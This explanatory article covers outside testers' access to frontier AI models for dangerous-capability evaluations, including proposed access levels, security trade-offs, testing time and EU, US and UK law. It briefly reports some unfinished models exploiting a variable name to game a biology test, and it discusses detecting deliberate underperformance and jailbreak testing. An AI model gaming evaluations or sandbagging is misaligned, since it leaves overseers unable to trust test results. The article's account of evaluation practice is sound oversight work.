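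What outside testers can find is limited by their access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three access levels so that testers, companies and regulators could describe access in the same terms. Each level combines access to the model, information about it, and time to test it.

| Level | What testers get | What it adds to a test | What it risks |
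|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black box | The model's answers and written reasoning, including from versions without refusals or filters; basic information; at least 20 business days | Finds obvious weaknesses and helps separate refusal from inability | Someone misuses or leaks what an unguarded model produces |
| AL2, grey box | Also fine-tuning, the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, and details of the company's own tests | Draws out hidden abilities and gives more precise results from fewer runs | Testers could infer parts of the model's design, or leak weaknesses in its filters |
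| AL3, white box | Also the model's internal activity, full test reports and transcripts, and more than 20 business days | Gives the best chance of finding hidden behaviour or deliberate underperformance | Testers could reconstruct parts of the model, or in the worst case its weights |

If a model does badly on a hacking test, testers with AL1 access can try a version that doesn't refuse. If they suspect the model is deliberately underperforming, AL2 access lets them train it on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps, and AL3 access lets them look for signs of this in the model's internal activity while it works.

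Transcripts can matter as much as access to the model. In a biology test that OpenAI has since retired, the model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some unfinished versions of the model worked out from the name of a variable in the test's software that only one would. OpenAI discovered this by analysing the transcripts, and an outsider who saw only the scores would probably have missed it.

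Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 the minimum for frontier models under the European Union's Code of Practice, and think AL2 is clearly within the companies' reach. As far as they knew, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model. The outside tests of Astra mixed elements of the lower two levels. SecureBio had a helpful-only version, and the private organisations that looked for jailbreaks could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request.

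### Security and time against self-grading

The companies' security argument has become stronger since Charnock and colleagues wrote in January. Criminals would like to have the access of a tester who can switch off a model's safeguards, and testers make mistakes. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the July tests in which agents attacked real targets were deliberately permissive. AISI has since changed its security, and OpenAI said in August that it would recommend security controls to outside testers. OpenAI says it aims to preserve rigorous independent evaluation while testing practices keep pace with the models.

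Still, security concerns only partly explain the limits on outside testers' access. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer can keep the weights on its own computers while testers work through a controlled interface, or can invite the testers to its offices. Other industries protect their secrets during audits with temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and records of who opened which file. These precautions take staff time, and they matter most for white-box access. Giving testers two more weeks with a model they can already access adds comparatively little risk.

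Testing time is also where practice has fallen furthest short. The Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra within 15 weekdays of getting access. There were only 18 weekdays between OpenAI's first public warning about GPT-6 Astra and its release, so a tester who started on the Monday after the warning could not have had 20 weekdays.

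Charnock and colleagues concede that longer tests can delay a release, and that a model may change so much in the meantime that outsiders test the wrong version. The second problem arose with GPT-5.5, but a company could deal with it by following a long test of an earlier version with a short check of the final one.

A lab can be criticized for grading its own models even if it acts in good faith. OpenAI rated its own model Critical, published Irregular's less alarming results beside its own, and reportedly held back a successor because it misbehaved. But an alarming rating doesn't prove impartiality, since it can also advertise a model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a related point about Anthropic's Mythos in April, suggesting in remarks quoted by Transformer that "fear-based marketing" was an effective way to justify keeping control of AI in a few hands.

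The critics have the stronger case on time and information, but the companies have fair reasons to be cautious about white-box access. Even with better access, outside testers couldn't stop a release they thought was unsafe. Testers who need a company's goodwill to get access to its next model may also hesitate to publish a damaging result.

### What the law requires

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to evaluate them and reduce serious risks since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties, demand access to a model, and evaluate it directly or appoint independent experts to do so. Developers can sign the Code of Practice to help show that they comply. The code calls for outside evaluators with "appropriate" access but does not define the term, and Charnock and colleagues wanted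 to define it.

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, rely mainly on what developers publish and report. In the UK, AISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and has no legal power to make them wait for its results.
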